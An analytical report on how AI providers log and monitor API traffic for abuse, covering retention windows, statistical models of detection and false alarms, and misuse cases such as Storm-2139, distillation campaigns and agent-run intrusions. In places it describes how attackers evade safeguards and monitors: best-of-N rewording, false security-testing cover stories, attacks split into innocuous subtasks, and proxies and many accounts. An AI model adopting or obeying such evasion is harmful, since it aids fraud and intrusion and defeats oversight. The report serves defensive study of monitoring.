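When a customer is exempt from abuse monitoring, nobody at Microsoft can compare a flag with the text that caused it. Suppose a novelist uses a writing tool built on Azure to draft a murder scene, and the classifier flags the violence. An employee who read the scene would probably recognise it as fiction and correct the mistake. If the tool's owner has the exemption, Microsoft has to rely on the classifier's result or the owner's explanation.

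These mistakes are probably most common in the cases that Microsoft employees would otherwise see. Microsoft normally brings in a person when automated review can't assess a complex case with enough confidence, so the exemption removes human judgement where the automated system's confidence is lowest.

The exemption also prevents Microsoft from reviewing earlier requests, because their text isn't stored. An automated system might classify a question as harmless on Monday, but the same account might send something much worse by Friday, giving Microsoft good reason to reconsider the question. If Microsoft had stored the text, an employee or an improved classifier could look at it again.

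The loss is smaller for requests that are obviously harmful on their own, because automated review still covers the whole prompt and output as Azure processes them.

If automated review suggests severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask an exempt customer to agree to human review, which reduces the risk of later suspension. But employees can then read only what arrives after the customer agrees.

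### Ten requests over two weeks

A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on Azure. Between 1 and 14 June, Azure's classifiers flag ten requests from the retailer's resource as jailbreak attempts. In each, someone tries to make the model ignore its instructions and write a message that appears to come from a bank. The filter blocks none of them. On 15 June, the pattern scores highly enough for Microsoft to investigate.

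The retailer's staff may be testing whether their chatbot can resist manipulation, or a fraudster may be using it to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords.

Suppose first that the retailer has the default settings and that Microsoft has stored all ten exchanges, the oldest of which is two weeks old. A Microsoft employee can look up each request by its ID and read the prompt. If the prompts mention "Example Bank" and carry test numbers, this is probably a security exercise. If they name a real bank and include a link to a copy of its login page, it is probably fraud. The employee can also see from the outputs whether the attempts worked. The model may have refused the first seven requests and written a convincing email in response to the last three.

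If Microsoft stored only a sample, say four of the ten exchanges, the employee could probably still tell a test from a fraud, but could miss the three emails that the model wrote.

Now suppose the retailer is under modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft's classifiers can flag the same ten requests, and Microsoft may have a record of the flags, but it doesn't store the prompts or outputs, and no employee reviews the case.

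| What an investigator would want to know | Default log | Modified abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| How many requests the system flagged, and when | Yes | Probably, if Microsoft keeps the flags |
| What the person asked for | Yes, for stored exchanges | No |
| Whether the model wrote the emails | Yes, for stored exchanges | No, unless an automated check recorded it |
| Whether the classifier made a mistake | Yes, by reading the text | Only with the customer's help |
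| Whether related requests escaped the classifier | Possibly, if Microsoft stored them | No |

Microsoft can still email the retailer and ask for an explanation. If the retailer keeps its own logs, it may be able to find the ten prompts and settle the matter in an afternoon. This works well when the customer is honest and the requests went through the customer's own software.

Relying on the customer's logs works badly if a fraudster has stolen the retailer's secret key. The fraudster can then send requests straight to Azure, so the chatbot's logs may have no record of them. Microsoft also can't rely on the customer's logs if the customer is the one committing fraud. If the retailer agrees to human review on 16 June, a Microsoft employee may be able to read an eleventh request but not the first ten.

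### OpenAI's two exemptions

If the retailer bought the model directly from OpenAI, it could apply for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Either would keep the ten prompts and outputs out of the abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from the logs, but that term may not cover the classifier results that the logs can also contain.

The exemptions differ in what happens to application state. With modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI would still keep its usual copy of each response from the Responses API, unless the retailer used background mode without explicitly requesting storage. With ZDR, OpenAI treats every Responses API or Chat Completions request as if storage were turned off, even if the customer requests it.

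Customers can apply OpenAI's exemptions more selectively than Microsoft's. Once OpenAI approves them, they can apply one exemption to all their traffic or choose a setting for each project, including no exemption. The bank with a fraud-analysis tool and a public chatbot could use ZDR for the tool and keep the default log for the chatbot. On Azure, it would have to put the two in separate subscriptions.

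OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. This shifts some of the monitoring to the customer, as do the commitments on Microsoft's form.

ZDR also limits automated checks. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its existing checks for ZDR customers assessed each interaction individually. Such a check of the fraudster's tenth request would not include the text of the first nine, although OpenAI can still count suspicious requests, as it does for cyber activity. That month, OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking across related interactions.

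Microsoft asks an exempt customer to agree to human review, whereas OpenAI can impose retention itself, for example under an option called Safety Retention.

Neither of OpenAI's exemptions covers images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images for manual review because the law requires OpenAI and other developers of frontier models to report apparent cases.

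The exception is too narrow to let OpenAI keep an ordinary text prompt that a classifier finds suspicious, so it wouldn't preserve any of the ten phishing requests. But it does preserve the evidence a reviewer needs to correct a classifier's mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a family's holiday photograph, for example, the reviewer can look at it and avoid reporting innocent people. Microsoft's description of modified abuse monitoring has no equivalent exception, although Microsoft presumably has similar reporting duties.

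### Data stored outside the United States

Some OpenAI customers have to get an exemption even if they don't object to abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI offers data residency, a setting that keeps a project's stored content in a chosen region. To choose any region outside the United States, the customer must get approval for abuse-monitoring controls and sign an amendment on retention. OpenAI lists nine such regions, including Europe, Japan, India and the United Kingdom. In eight of them, the project must use modified abuse monitoring or ZDR.

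OpenAI therefore keeps no default content log for this traffic. If a fraudster stole a key to a Japanese company's project with data residency in Japan, OpenAI's investigators would have no thirty-day log of the prompts to read, even if the company had wanted one. Europe is a partial exception because OpenAI also accepts two other arrangements there that let it retain some content for safety purposes.

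The rule depends on the data residency setting, not the customer's location. A Japanese company that uses OpenAI's API without choosing a region has the default thirty-day log, like an American one. Data residency also doesn't cover account information, usage statistics and other data that contains no customer content. OpenAI may store these elsewhere, so investigators could still see that the stolen key had been used unusually heavily.

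OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why it requires an exemption. Keeping no content log may be simpler than running a separate log, with its own reviewers, in each region. Microsoft does run regional logs for Azure, so it is possible, at least for a company of its size. A French company can keep Azure's default monitoring and have its stored prompts stay in the geography it chose, with reviewers in the European Economic Area.

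## How the length of the window limits detection

Even if a provider keeps the default log, the length of the retention window limits what its investigators can find. How much it limits them depends on whether they are trying to detect an ongoing campaign, reconstruct one after a tip, or search old traffic again with a better classifier.

Automated systems detect misuse campaigns by looking for patterns in recent traffic. Anthropic plans to have such systems analyse a rolling window for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. A pattern shows up only if the window contains enough suspicious requests at once, so a campaign that spreads its requests over a longer period is harder to detect.

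Reconstruction starts from outside evidence. If a bank reports a phishing email on 20 June, the provider's investigators can look for the prompts used to write it. If the log holds all traffic, the prompts don't need to have been flagged, but the window must extend back from 20 June to the day they were sent.

Security teams already search their old logs again for threats they missed. In Google Security Operations, a platform for analysing such logs, a new detection rule immediately starts checking incoming events. A team can also run the rule on stored events, which Google's *Run a rule against historical data* calls a retrohunt. An AI provider could likewise run an improved classifier on stored prompts, but only on those still within its retention window.

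### A simple counting model

A counting model shows how the window affects the chance of noticing a campaign. Suppose an account's requests attract flags at random, at an average rate of r a day. The provider looks at the last W days and raises an alert if it finds at least k flags. The average number of flags in the window is m = rW. If the flags arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, and the probability of an alert is:

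P(alert) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

All the rates in the examples that follow are illustrative and don't describe any provider's traffic.

Suppose a slow campaign attracts one flag every ten days on average, and the provider raises an alert at five flags. A 30-day window contains three flags on average, and the probability of five or more is 1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 3.375), or 18%. The provider usually misses the campaign because five flags span about forty days on average, so the first has usually dropped out of the window by the time the fifth arrives. In a 90-day window, the average is nine flags and the probability of an alert is 95%.

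Innocent customers also get flagged, for example when a classifier marks a novelist's murder scene as violent. Suppose an ordinary account gets 0.02 flags a day, or one every fifty days. Its chance of reaching five flags in a 30-day window is 0.04%, or about 390 false alarms per million accounts. In a 90-day window, the chance is 3.6%, or about 36,400 false alarms per million. Tripling the window makes the provider about five times as likely to notice the campaign, but produces 92 times as many false alarms.

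The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring more flags:

| Window | Flags needed | Chance of noticing the campaign | False alarms per million ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 58% | 23,100 |
| 30 days | 5 | 18% | 390 |
| 90 days | 5 | 95% | 36,400 |
| 90 days | 8 | 68% | 560 |
| 90 days | 9 | 54% | 110 |

With a 90-day window and a threshold of eight, the provider detects 68% of these campaigns instead of 18%, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.06%, close to the original 0.04%. With a threshold of nine, it has fewer false alarms than under the original settings and still detects three times as many campaigns. If it instead kept the 30-day window and lowered the threshold to three, it would detect only 58% of the campaigns, with a false-alarm rate of 2.31%.

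A longer window improves detection at a similar false-alarm rate, but only if the provider resets the threshold. It helps because chance matters less as the counts grow. An ordinary account can have a high count in one month by chance, but it is much less likely to have three such months in a row.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies the same kind of model to systems that screen a population for many suspicious attributes at once. Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, so the average person has five matches. Even if the system flags only people with 15 or more matches, three times the average, it produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

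Pollanen also examined the effect of keeping the threshold fixed as the amount of data grows. False alerts become much more common as an innocent person's average count approaches the threshold. In the flag example, an ordinary account averages five flags over 250 days, so a provider still using a five-flag rule would raise an alert on 56% of its ordinary accounts.

### What false alarms cost

Campaigns are presumably rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose 100 accounts in a million are running the slow campaign. With a 30-day window and a threshold of five, about one alert in 22 is real. If the provider extends the window to 90 days without changing the threshold, only about one in 390 is real. If it also raises the threshold to eight, about one in nine is real.

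People often overlook this effect and judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection, which looks for attackers inside computer networks, needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and concludes that the field still has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate needs to be.

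Anthropic says that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. If each review took ten minutes, 390 false alarms would take about 65 hours and 36,400 would take about 6,000 hours. A provider without enough reviewer time has to leave alerts unread or let an automated system decide, which could suspend honest customers.

False alarms would also fall mainly on certain customers. An honest security firm whose work attracts 0.06 flags a day, three times the ordinary rate, would have a 3.6% chance of a false alarm with a 30-day window and a threshold of five. That is 92 times the chance for an ordinary account with the same window and threshold, and the same as an ordinary account's chance with a 90-day window. Pollanen found a similar disparity between two hypothetical neighbourhoods of equal size. Residents of the more heavily watched one were four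 times as likely to match each attribute, but they received about 23 times as many false alerts.

### Fast and slow campaigns

A provider doesn't need a long window to detect a fast campaign. If the campaign attracts one flag a day on average, a provider with a threshold of five flags has an 83% chance of noticing it in a seven-day window and is almost certain to notice it within thirty days. Counting flags over ninety days would barely improve detection and would produce more false alarms.

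Investigators rarely know in advance how fast a campaign will move or how long it will last. *Analysis of cosmic ray data* describes the same problem in searches for bursts of particles. The standard calculation needs a fixed window length, which researchers can't always specify before they find a burst.

A provider can run several windows over the same log, such as seven days for fast campaigns and thirty days for slower ones. Keeping data for longer therefore doesn't by itself cause more false alarms, but counting flags over the whole period without adjusting the threshold does.

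Abuse can also begin on the day an account opens, before the provider has a full window of history. Some earlier mathematical results covered only changes that began after a full window of observations, but *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) gives limits on false alarms and on the chance of detection that apply whenever the change begins. Covering early changes is especially important for one common method if the window is longer than the shortest change the method needs to detect.

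A provider could also use CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. CUSUM keeps a running total that rises when the data look more like abuse than ordinary use, and raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) relates detection delay to the frequency of false alarms. If false alarms on an account come γ days apart on average, the worst-case average delay is about (ln γ)/I days, where I measures how clearly a day's data distinguish abuse from ordinary use. When false alarms are rare, no other method can make this delay much shorter.

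For the slow campaign, I = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02) − (0.1 − 0.02), or about 0.081. If the provider accepts one false alarm per ordinary account every 10,000 days, or about 100 a day across a million accounts, the delay is about 114 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 28 days. Thirty days of flags are therefore probably too few to detect a campaign this slow, however the provider analyses them, unless it has other evidence or tolerates many false alarms. But CUSUM doesn't need the original text, so a provider could keep the running total after deleting the prompts.

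### Clustered flags and repeated checks

Real flags don't arrive independently. The novelist may get no flags for months and then five in an afternoon while rewriting one chapter. If all flags came in groups of five, at the same average rates as before, a single group would trigger an alert. In a 30-day window, the chance of noticing the campaign would rise from 18% to 45%, but false alarms would rise from 390 to about 113,000 per million ordinary accounts.

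The provider could reduce this problem by counting the days on which an account is flagged instead of the individual flags. The novelist's afternoon would then count once, while a campaign that was flagged on five separate days would still reach the threshold. Accounts also differ in how often they are flagged, and Pollanen notes that these differences make very high counts more common than the simple model predicts.

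The model also assumes that the provider checks each account once. A system that uses a rolling window checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance for an account to reach the threshold. Statisticians study this with the scan statistic, which *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* defines as the largest number of events in any window of a given length within a longer period. This number is never smaller than the count in a window chosen beforehand, so repeated checks raise the rates of both detection and false alarms.

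Checking the window continuously instead of once greatly increases both the chance of detection and the number of false alarms. Suppose the slow campaign lasts ninety days and the provider continuously checks a 30-day window with a threshold of five. An exact formula for a period three windows long gives about a 65% chance of at least one alert, compared with 18% for a single check. Over the same ninety days, continuous checking would produce about 3,600 false alarms per million ordinary accounts, compared with 390 for a single check. Over a year, it would produce about 18,000.

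Repeated checks therefore make up for much of the weakness of a short window, but they add false alarms. If the accounts are new, a provider with a 90-day window and a threshold of eight detects 68% of campaigns by the ninetieth day, with 560 false alarms per million accounts. Continuous checking doesn't change these figures because no flag has dropped out of the window by then. The longer window detects about as many campaigns as repeated checks of the short one, with about a sixth as many false alarms.

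### Linked accounts and missed requests

The provider also has to count flags from connected accounts together. If one campaign attracts three flags on one account and three on another, a threshold of five produces no alert unless the provider knows the accounts are connected. OpenAI names coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect.

Combining too many users causes the opposite problem. Suppose a customer runs a chatbot for 100 people, each averaging 0.02 flags a day, and doesn't send safety identifiers. The provider sees one account with about sixty flags every thirty days. An alert set at five flags would trigger whether or not any of these people was planning harm.

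*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tests a system that links related requests across accounts. The system groups requests with similar content and occasionally uses a language model to assess a suspicious group as a whole. The researchers mixed simulated cyber attacks with 100 times as many harmless conversations and compared this system with one that checked each conversation separately. When both systems refused something in about 1.5% of the harmless conversations, the cross-account system caught 65.8% of the attacks and the other caught 55%. The cross-account system also caught attacks earlier, but its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic became very large.

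In early versions of the experiment's system, ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives, which also supports the counting model's prediction about long memories. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious examples from each group. The attacks were simulated, so the percentages don't show how well a provider would do on live traffic, but ambiguous examples kept too long could easily cause false positives there too.

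The classifier may also miss harmful requests, so the rate r at which it flags an account can be much lower than the rate at which the account sends them. Suppose the slow campaign sends one harmful request a day and the classifier catches one in ten. If an improved classifier caught one in five without flagging ordinary accounts more often, r would double to 0.2. The chance of noticing the campaign in a single 30-day window would rise from 18% to about 71%, slightly more than the provider gained by tripling the window and raising the threshold to eight.

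A better classifier can therefore sometimes replace a longer window. Neither helps if no single request attracts a flag, as in Houze's example.

### How much of a campaign investigators can still read

After a tip, investigators need the text of the requests, and the number of flags matters much less. Suppose a campaign lasted T days, someone discovers it d days after it ended, and the provider keeps all traffic for W days. On the day of discovery, the log reaches back W days. The last d of those days came after the campaign, which leaves W − d days in which the campaign could have been active. The share that investigators can still read is:

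Readable share = max(0, min(W − d, T)) / T

The formula assumes that the campaign's requests were spread evenly over its T days. Three cases show how the share varies:

| Length of campaign (T) | Discovery after its end (d) | Readable with a 30-day window | Readable with a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5 days | 100% | 100% |
| 180 days | 0 days | 17% | 50% |
| 20 days | 40 days | 0% | 100% |

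Investigators can read every request in a campaign if the campaign's length plus the time between its end and its discovery is no more than the retention window. In the first case, the total is 25 days, so a 30-day log contains the oldest request. In the second, someone discovers the campaign on its last day, but the provider has already deleted the requests from the first 150 days. In the third, the provider had finished deleting the requests ten days before anyone had a reason to look.

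The logs that survive always cover the end of a campaign. For the 180-day campaign, investigators might be able to read the final phishing emails but not the early requests in which the attacker chose targets or tested the safeguards. Those early requests may be the ones that show intent or connect the account to others.

The provider keeps deleting old requests until it places a hold. Suppose a 20-day campaign ended ten days before the provider received a tip about it. With a 30-day window, investigators can still read all of it on the day of the tip. If they spend five days confirming that the tip is credible before they place the hold, only 75% of it remains.

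The readable share can be higher if the provider keeps flagged content for longer, as Anthropic can, and lower if it logs only flagged traffic. With modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR), W and the readable share are both zero for ordinary text.

Keeping logs for longer never makes reconstructions of past activity less accurate, because investigators already have a reason to look at a particular account or period. The drawback is mainly for customers who worry about leaks, such as hospitals, because the provider holds more of their data at any moment.

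### Searching old traffic again

The window also limits how much old abuse an improved classifier can find. If abuse has continued steadily for a year, a 30-day log would let the provider check about 8% of the requests, and a 90-day log about 25%.

False alarms grow more slowly here than in the counting model. Suppose the provider receives a million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them. Searching thirty days of traffic produces about 300 false flags, and searching ninety days produces about 900. The number grows in proportion to the window because the classifier evaluates each request separately and the flags don't have to add up to a threshold.

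The search itself can take time. Google schedules retrohunts according to available computing resources and warns that completion times vary. If an AI provider waited a week to search a 30-day log, it would lose the oldest week of traffic unless it first placed a hold on deletion.

Running the improved classifier on stored traffic can also help the provider notice ongoing campaigns, because the provider can immediately count up to thirty days of new flags. If it ran the classifier only on new requests, flags from the slow campaign would take weeks to build up.

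## Threats that show up within thirty days

Some kinds of abuse leave a recognisable pattern within hours to weeks. They include rewording a refused request until it works, using a stolen API key, querying a model in bulk to copy it, and running intrusions with an AI agent. A provider that logs all traffic for thirty days should have enough data to notice any of these. Anthropic and Microsoft have described cases, but they rarely say how old the decisive log entries were, so it is hard to tell how many days of logs were needed.

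### Rewording a refused request

Best-of-N jailbreaking appears in the logs as a large number of near-identical requests, most of which the model refuses. One refusal is weak evidence of an attack, because innocent users are also refused and often rephrase their questions.

The attack can take only minutes. If each variation has a one per cent chance of success, as in the earlier example, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get the first harmful answer. Software that sends one request a second would make 100 attempts in under two minutes and all 300 in five. An hour of stored traffic is plenty to recognise the attack, but by then the attacker probably has the answer. To prevent the attack, the provider has to compare requests as they arrive. Older entries help the provider find out afterwards what harmful information the model returned and what else the account asked for.

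Slowing down doesn't help the attacker much. If the 300 variations were spread evenly over ninety days, a 30-day log would still contain 100 of them. Reducing that to ten would take 900 days. Using many accounts works better, since 300 accounts that each send one variation look harmless until someone connects them.

Microsoft has documented prompt rewording in more detail than Anthropic, which doesn't describe a particular case of best-of-N jailbreaking. Microsoft's investigators studied people who used stolen access to Azure OpenAI to make sexualised images of celebrities. These users kept changing prompts that the filters had blocked and shared the methods that worked. When a filter rejected a request for an image of a celebrity, some described the person's appearance instead.

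According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a US federal court, their software told users whether Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking the content rules, so they could learn which wording to avoid. People chose the new wording here, whereas best-of-N sends variations in bulk. Both leave a refused request followed by close variants in the logs.

If an account is refused an image of a named celebrity and then describes that person's hair and face instead, the sequence suggests an attempt to get round the safeguards. The description alone would look like an ordinary request. Microsoft's analysts concluded from the prompts and images that users clearly meant to get round the safeguards, and the company then fixed the weaknesses they had exploited.

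### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

The people making these images belonged to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and the rest used them to make images. The network gained access with API keys belonging to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft said in the announcement that members had scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint, filed the same day, it said it didn't know exactly how they had obtained all the keys.

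A stolen key shows up as a change in the customer's usual traffic, such as a sudden rise in volume or a new kind of request. A single request may look normal, because the key is valid and the content may be harmless. Microsoft lists three unidentified people, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who accessed its systems unlawfully but didn't seem to have generated anything that broke its content rules. A classifier that looks only for harmful content would probably have missed them.

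The network also hid its users from Azure by sending their requests through a reverse proxy, a server that attached a stolen key to each request and passed it on, so many people could appear to be one customer. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one such proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but didn't confirm the number.

Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024. It says it learned of the first stolen key on a Friday afternoon, most likely 26 July. The incident team revoked that key, then saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* dates the discovery to July and August. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, and in February 2025 it named four of them.

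If Microsoft discovered the abuse on 26 July, a thirty-day log would have gone back to 26 June. Microsoft hasn't said when the network started using stolen keys, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse the log covered. Even prompts logged on the day of discovery would have expired by late August, more than three months before the lawsuit. Microsoft must therefore have preserved any log entries it wanted to use in court, or found the same evidence elsewhere.

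The complaint suggests that Microsoft had a full log to search, because it repeats the company's 2024 statement that Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and outputs for up to thirty days. But the complaint also uses the older wording for the review process, so it is better evidence of what Azure stored when Microsoft discovered the abuse than of what Azure stored in 2025.

Investigators also had evidence from outside the log. The proxy recorded users' prompts and saved their images to a computer in Virginia. Microsoft attaches metadata called Content Credentials to images made with its AI, which helped investigators establish the source of many of the images they found. The message board had already led them to other stolen keys. Prompts were useful to the investigation, but Microsoft doesn't say which of the prompts its analysts studied came from Azure's own log, so the case doesn't show that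 the thirty-day log was necessary.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case with a clearer duration. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, stole a victim's AI API keys from its software vendors and used one for roughly three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. One of the affiliates also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

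The attackers used the stolen key for three weeks. With a thirty-day log, investigators could have read everything the attackers sent if someone had reported the theft within about nine days of the key's last use. A seven-day log would have given them at most the final week.

### Copying a model through bulk queries

A company can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. AI developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese AI developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 16 million exchanges in total:

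| Developer | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | Evidence linking the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, image analysis | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
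| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, or about 22 a day if spread over thirty days. A busy programmer might send that many. Some accounts probably sent far more, but a per-account volume limit could still miss many of the others.

Individual prompts can look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like this, but they don't send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as signs that someone was dividing one job among them.

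The length of the window matters little for noticing a campaign of this size; the hard part is recognising that the accounts belong together. If MiniMax had spread its 13 million exchanges evenly over a year, a thirty-day log would have contained more than a million of them and a one-day log about 36,000. DeepSeek's smaller campaign, spread the same way, would have left about 12,000 exchanges in a thirty-day log and 400 in a one-day log.

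Detecting copying is harder when the traffic comes through resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks also split their requests between Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so each company's log may hold only part of a campaign. Anthropic says it identified some of the actors with help from other companies in the industry that had seen them on their own platforms.

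The MiniMax case is the best evidence that watching traffic over time helped. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. To see that shift, Anthropic needed a record of which models the accounts had used the day before. Account names, times and model names would have been enough, though Anthropic presumably needed the prompts to tell which skills MiniMax was after.

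Anthropic gives no start or end dates for any of the three campaigns, so they can't be placed on a timeline. The totals also don't prove that thirty days of logs were enough to measure the campaigns, because Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer and could have added to a running count as the exchanges arrived.

These accusations also come from one company, Anthropic, which says it has high confidence in them but hasn't published the traffic behind them. It uses them to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Its counts of suspicious exchanges come from its own systems and are probably reliable, but it is harder for an outsider to check whether each developer was responsible.

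Detection hasn't ended the copying. The operators of these networks replace banned accounts with new ones, and Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek again in its September 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the only case involving its most capable models was a case of copying.

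### Intrusions and extortion run by AI agents

Anthropic argues that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion "only surface" when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. It has published a detailed example of each, and the espionage example supports this claim much better than the extortion example does.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist, whom the company calls GTG-2002, who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to find vulnerable systems, collect passwords, steal data and decide how much money to demand. The extortionist demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, in ransom notes that usually set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month", including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

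The purpose would be obvious to anyone who read the requests together, because one account went from scanning networks to analysing stolen accounts to writing threats, and then did the same to other organisations. Some individual requests were also suspicious. The extortionist had Claude Code disguise malware as Microsoft tools and write ransom notes containing victims' financial figures. An instruction file supplied with every interaction described attack methods and gave a cover story about authorised security testing, so a classifier checking a single request presumably received some of that context.

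Anthropic banned the accounts and started building a classifier for this kind of activity, as well as another detection method. It doesn't say how it found the extortionist. Its response suggests that a better classifier could have caught things the existing checks missed, perhaps without a longer log.

The timing is also uncertain. In a later report, Anthropic dated these findings to June 2025, two months before it published them. The phrase "just the last month" suggests that the operation had been running for longer. A month is also about what a thirty-day log would hold, so the count of 17 may be limited by how far back the investigators could see. They may also have chosen a month because it was convenient for reporting.

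Detecting the espionage campaign depended more on the pattern across requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

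The group kept the plan in its own software, outside Claude, so an inline classifier that saw only one task would have lacked it, as Claude did. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This is the most direct statement in any of these reports that a pattern over time, not a single request, exposed an attacker.

Repeated tasks make an attacker easier to identify. Suppose one in 10,000 of the accounts that send security tasks belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest tester to send each task. After one task, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about one in 5,000. After ten, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times what they were at the start, and the chance is about one in eleven. After twenty, the chance is about 99%.

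Real tasks don't provide independent evidence of misuse. An honest tester who scans a network is likely to try passwords next, so the provider learns little more from seeing the second task. More useful evidence comes from things that honest testers rarely do, such as working on about thirty organisations in several countries, or sorting stolen files by their value to an intelligence service. A provider can notice these only by comparing tasks.

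The group's speed also made it detectable. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which no person could do by hand. In Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Extracting a database took two to six hours. A provider could have seen this pace in a single day of traffic.

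Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, dates the whole campaign to September. If MITRE is right and Anthropic detected the campaign on 15 September, it was at most two weeks old, and a thirty-day log would have contained all of it. Ten days later, the log would still have covered the whole campaign, because it would have gone back to 26 August. But MITRE may have taken its date from Anthropic's report, which gives the date of detection, not the date of the first request.

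The log probably mattered more during those ten days than in first detecting the activity. Request counts might have been enough to show that an account was sending far too many, but Anthropic also described the cover stories, the division of tasks and the kinds of data the group stole. It could hardly have done this without reading stored prompts and outputs. The investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

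These may not have been the thirty-day API logs. Customers can run Claude Code on a consumer subscription or through the API. Anthropic has different retention rules for the two and doesn't say which kind of account either attacker used.

Attackers in 2026 worked at a similar speed. Anthropic reports that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token (a credential that works much like an API key) to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over forty companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

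A single intrusion can fit in a thirty-day log even if the attacker's wider campaign doesn't. The same report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that spent several days studying stolen drone software and targeted more than twenty organisations. Investigators with a thirty-day log might see all of one theft but not the earlier work that led the group to that target.

### Measuring what a wider view adds

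Reports of caught attackers don't show how many others got away or whether a simpler monitor would have caught the same people. Researchers can test for both in an experiment, because they know which traffic is harmful and can run different monitors on it.

In the experiment by Brown and colleagues described earlier, linking conversations across accounts reduced the share of simulated cyber attacks that went undetected from 45% to about 34%.

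The error rate of about 1.5% would also be a serious problem at a large provider. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interfere with about 15,000 of them. It would probably want a much lower rate before suspending anyone automatically, and the cross-account monitor's advantage might be larger or smaller at that rate.

The researchers compared linking conversations with treating them separately. Their result supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's view that some attacks are easier to catch across conversations. They didn't compare retention periods, such as three days and thirty, so the result doesn't show how long a provider should store conversations.

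The amount of text a monitor has to process limits how much it can compare. Suppose an account sends 300 requests of equal length, and a language model rereads the account's whole history each time a new request arrives. It reads one request, then two, and so on up to 300, for a total of 300 × 301 / 2, or 45,150. A monitor that reads each request once reads only 300, so rereading the history means processing about 150 times as much text.

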